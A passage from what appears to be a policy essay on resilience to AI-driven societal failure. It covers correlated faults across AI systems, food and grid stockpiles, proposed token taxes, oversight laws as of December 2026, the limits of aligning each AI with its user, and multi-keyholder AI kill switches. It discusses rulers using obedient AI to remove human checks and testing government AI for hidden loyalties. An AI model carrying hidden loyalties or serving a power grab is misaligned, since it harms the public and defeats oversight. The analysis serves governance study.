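Sienicki and Sienicki want the checks on important decisions to have fewer faults in common when the possible consequences are worse.

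Systems from different suppliers can still have the same faults. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than would be expected by chance. AI models may have this problem too. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, in one set of tests, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A water company would probably be safer with one AI system and a crew that can turn the valves by hand than with two AI systems.

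An independent backup costs money and sits idle most of the time, so companies are tempted to go without one. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to plan how they would leave a technology supplier they depend on. Such a plan helps if the supplier goes bankrupt, but it helps less if the next supplier's AI makes the same mistakes.

### Food and power for a long outage

Stockpiles give people more time to repair whatever has failed. Finland keeps enough grain for at least six months. Switzerland requires companies to hold three to four months' supply of staple foods, which costs each person roughly 10 to 15 francs a year.

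A year's supply for everyone would be a much bigger project. About 250 kilograms of wheat provides 2,300 calories a day for a year. At $250 a tonne, that costs

0.25 × $250 ≈ $63

per person, or about $500 billion for the world, before storage. It would also take some two billion tonnes, about two-thirds of the world's yearly cereal harvest. If countries set aside 5 per cent of each harvest, they would need about 14 years to build up the stock.

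Sienicki and Sienicki warn that recovery arrangements may depend on the infrastructure they are meant to replace. Grain stores would therefore have to be near people, in case no lorries are running, and could not rely on electronic locks. Countries would also need spare parts for their electricity grids. American power companies have shared spare transformers since 2006, but these could not replace all of a country's transformers at once.

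If repairs took longer than the food lasted, people would have to farm without fertiliser or diesel, and seed and hand tools would matter more than grain. Norway's seed vault on Svalbard stores duplicate seeds for seed banks around the world, and scientists withdrew some in 2015 after the war in Syria cut them off from their collection in Aleppo. These preparations could save billions of people from famine, but they would do less to prevent extinction, since many small farmers would probably survive without them.

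### The token tax and other incomes without wages

Governments could tax AI to support people who can't earn wages. AI companies charge for the text their models process by the *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, set as a percentage of their price. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. Smaller AI companies would be exempt.

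AI companies could underreport their tokens, so the firm that runs the data centre would check in up to three stages. It would first try to verify the count without seeing inside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount for that type of model, an idea taken from Norway's taxes on oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produced its output. Nobody has yet solved the technical problems of the first two stages, and companies would resist the third because it could expose their secrets.

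A business could also avoid the tax by running a free, open model on its own computers. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such businesses. They admit that the United States could threaten tariffs, as it did over European digital services taxes, but they hope that a group of countries acting together could resist.

They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation because a more efficient model does the same work with less computation but the same number of tokens. But their example taxes the price of tokens, so if greater efficiency halved the price and people bought no more tokens, the revenue would halve too. A fixed tax per token would avoid this.

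The more serious weakness is that the tax would exempt sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. The exemption makes sense while people are the main customers, which is the only stage of the economy the proposal covers. But the automated companies in Critch and Russell's story trade mostly with each other, so the tax would raise very little when people needed the revenue most.

A 10 per cent tax on token sales also couldn't feed everyone today. Three dollars a day for everyone would cost $9 trillion a year. To raise that much, the tax would need annual token sales of $90 trillion, about four-fifths of the world's present output.

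*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an American version that three members of the House of Representatives introduced. Large AI companies would pay 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever was greater, and the rates would rise once unemployment passed 5 per cent. But the official unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so people who had given up looking would not help trigger the increase.

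The token tax is only one of many options, as the title of Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) suggests. According to *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), by the law firm Akin, Senator Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate's tax committee in 2027, has drafted a tax on receipts from data centre services. The tax could apply to a business that ran its own model in a rented data centre. Akin thinks Congress is more likely to remove tax breaks for data centres than to pass the whole draft.

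People could also receive shares instead of benefits. Osmonbekov reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans part of each company. If a public fund holds the shares, people would still depend on the government for payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's highest court let the cut stand. If people hold the shares themselves, they may sell them. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold them cheaply within a couple of years.

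### Limits on secret and unaccountable use

Laws could restore some of the human checks that a ruler removes by replacing soldiers and officials with AI. These laws could require human approval for certain actions, let outsiders test government AI for hidden loyalties, and protect employees who report abuse. Following such rules takes time, and officials can usually claim that secrecy is necessary.

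Secret oversight can become a formality. A special American court has approved surveillance in national security cases since 1979. By 2012 it had rejected 11 of about 33,900 requests, though its judges say they required changes to many others before approving them. The court heard only from the government, so it depended on officials to be honest.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring any AI company worth at least $1 billion to get permission from Congress to operate and to renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Executives would certify the company's safety every three months under penalty of perjury, and unions and the public would have seats on its board. No company could own both AI models and the infrastructure they run on. Jayapal has not yet introduced the proposal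 as a bill, and the proposal doesn't define "AI company". It would also give Congress a great deal of power over which companies could exist.

### What the law covered in December 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing dependence and loss of judgement. Its rules for high-risk systems cover AI that helps keep water, gas and electricity supplies safe. People must be able to override or stop such a system, and its makers must help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in July moved them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Even then, a company could comply without employing anyone who can run the service if the AI is unavailable.

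Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, but it does not require them to hire outside auditors. New York's law on advanced AI takes effect in January 2027. New York City already requires yearly independent audits of hiring software, but only for discrimination.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, includes outside audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, although Trump calls it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire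 their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

AI companies have no common auditor or test, so each can choose who checks its work. Enron, an American energy company, also had an outside auditor, which approved accounts that hid the company's debts until shortly before it went bankrupt in 2001. Lau and colleagues report that a bill in Congress may add mandatory audits of AI that helps build new AI, but the bill had not passed when they wrote.

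| Route | Closest law or agreement in the EU or US | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance and complacency | None; family benefits have other aims | A decline over centuries |
| Dependence | EU oversight duties, from December 2027 | The ability to work without AI |
| Loss of confidence in judgement | EU ban on harmful manipulation, since February 2025 | People who defer to AI without being manipulated |
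| Economy stops providing | Ordinary taxes and benefits | An income that grows as AI replaces wages |
| Failure of control systems | EU cybersecurity rules and American grid standards | One AI fault shared by many industries |
| Control by a small group | California's law and the White House accord | Secret use by governments |

No law in the table was written to prevent falling births from causing human extinction, or to keep people fed in an economy that no longer needs their work. The AI Act also exempts military and national security uses, which a government planning to seize power would probably rely on.

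### Would it be enough to align each AI with its user?

Some of these outcomes could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user wanted. For example, an assistant that helps a woman enjoy life without children is serving her well, and a dictator's army of perfectly obedient machines is aligned with the dictator.

Competition can have the same effect. Suppose ten companies share a river. Each can take extra water worth $3 million to it, but this does $1 million of damage to each of the ten. An AI that serves one company will correctly advise taking the water, because the company gains

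3 − 1 = 2

million dollars. If all ten follow the same good advice, each ends up with

3 − 10 = −7

million. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want research into aligning whole systems of people, institutions and AI, though they say there is not yet a compelling picture of what success would look like.

80,000 Hours lists, among the reasons not to prioritise the problem, the argument that advanced AI would help people solve it if they avoided AI's other dangers. In the river example, ten good advisers would all foresee the loss. They could draft an agreement to leave the water alone, work out a fair way to share it and detect anyone who cheated. Advisers could also warn a government that it had too few grid operators, or explain a complicated law to the people it affected.

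This is a strong argument when everyone who stands to lose takes part in the decision. But suppose the ten companies could all profit by ruining the water of a village downstream. Their advisers would have no reason to object. The village's own adviser could explain the danger, but to stop the companies, the villagers would still need a court, a vote or something the companies wanted. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with other AI systems. Such delegates could help people use their remaining power more effectively, but could not replace power that people had already lost.

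### Who should hold the off switch?

Some of these measures conflict. Crowell & Moring reports support in both American parties for mandatory AI "kill switches". A central switch could shut down dangerous systems quickly, but if a country's electricity and food depended on AI, whoever held the switch could threaten to cut off a city or a rival.

Suppose each keyholder independently has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to misuse the switch and a 10 per cent chance of failing to act in a real emergency.

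| Who can use the switch | Chance of misuse | Chance that it fails in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Any three of five together | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| All five together | 1 in 3 million | 41% |

Requiring three of five people is safer in both respects than relying on one person. The organisation that manages internet addresses uses a similar arrangement. At least three of seven trusted volunteers take part whenever its staff use one of the internet's most important security keys.

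Five keyholders are much safer than one only if they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. If one president appoints all five, or all five ask the same AI whether the emergency is real, they may be little better than one person. They would also need to know that people could survive the shutdown. Without trained operators and stocks of food, even honest keyholders might not dare to use the switch.
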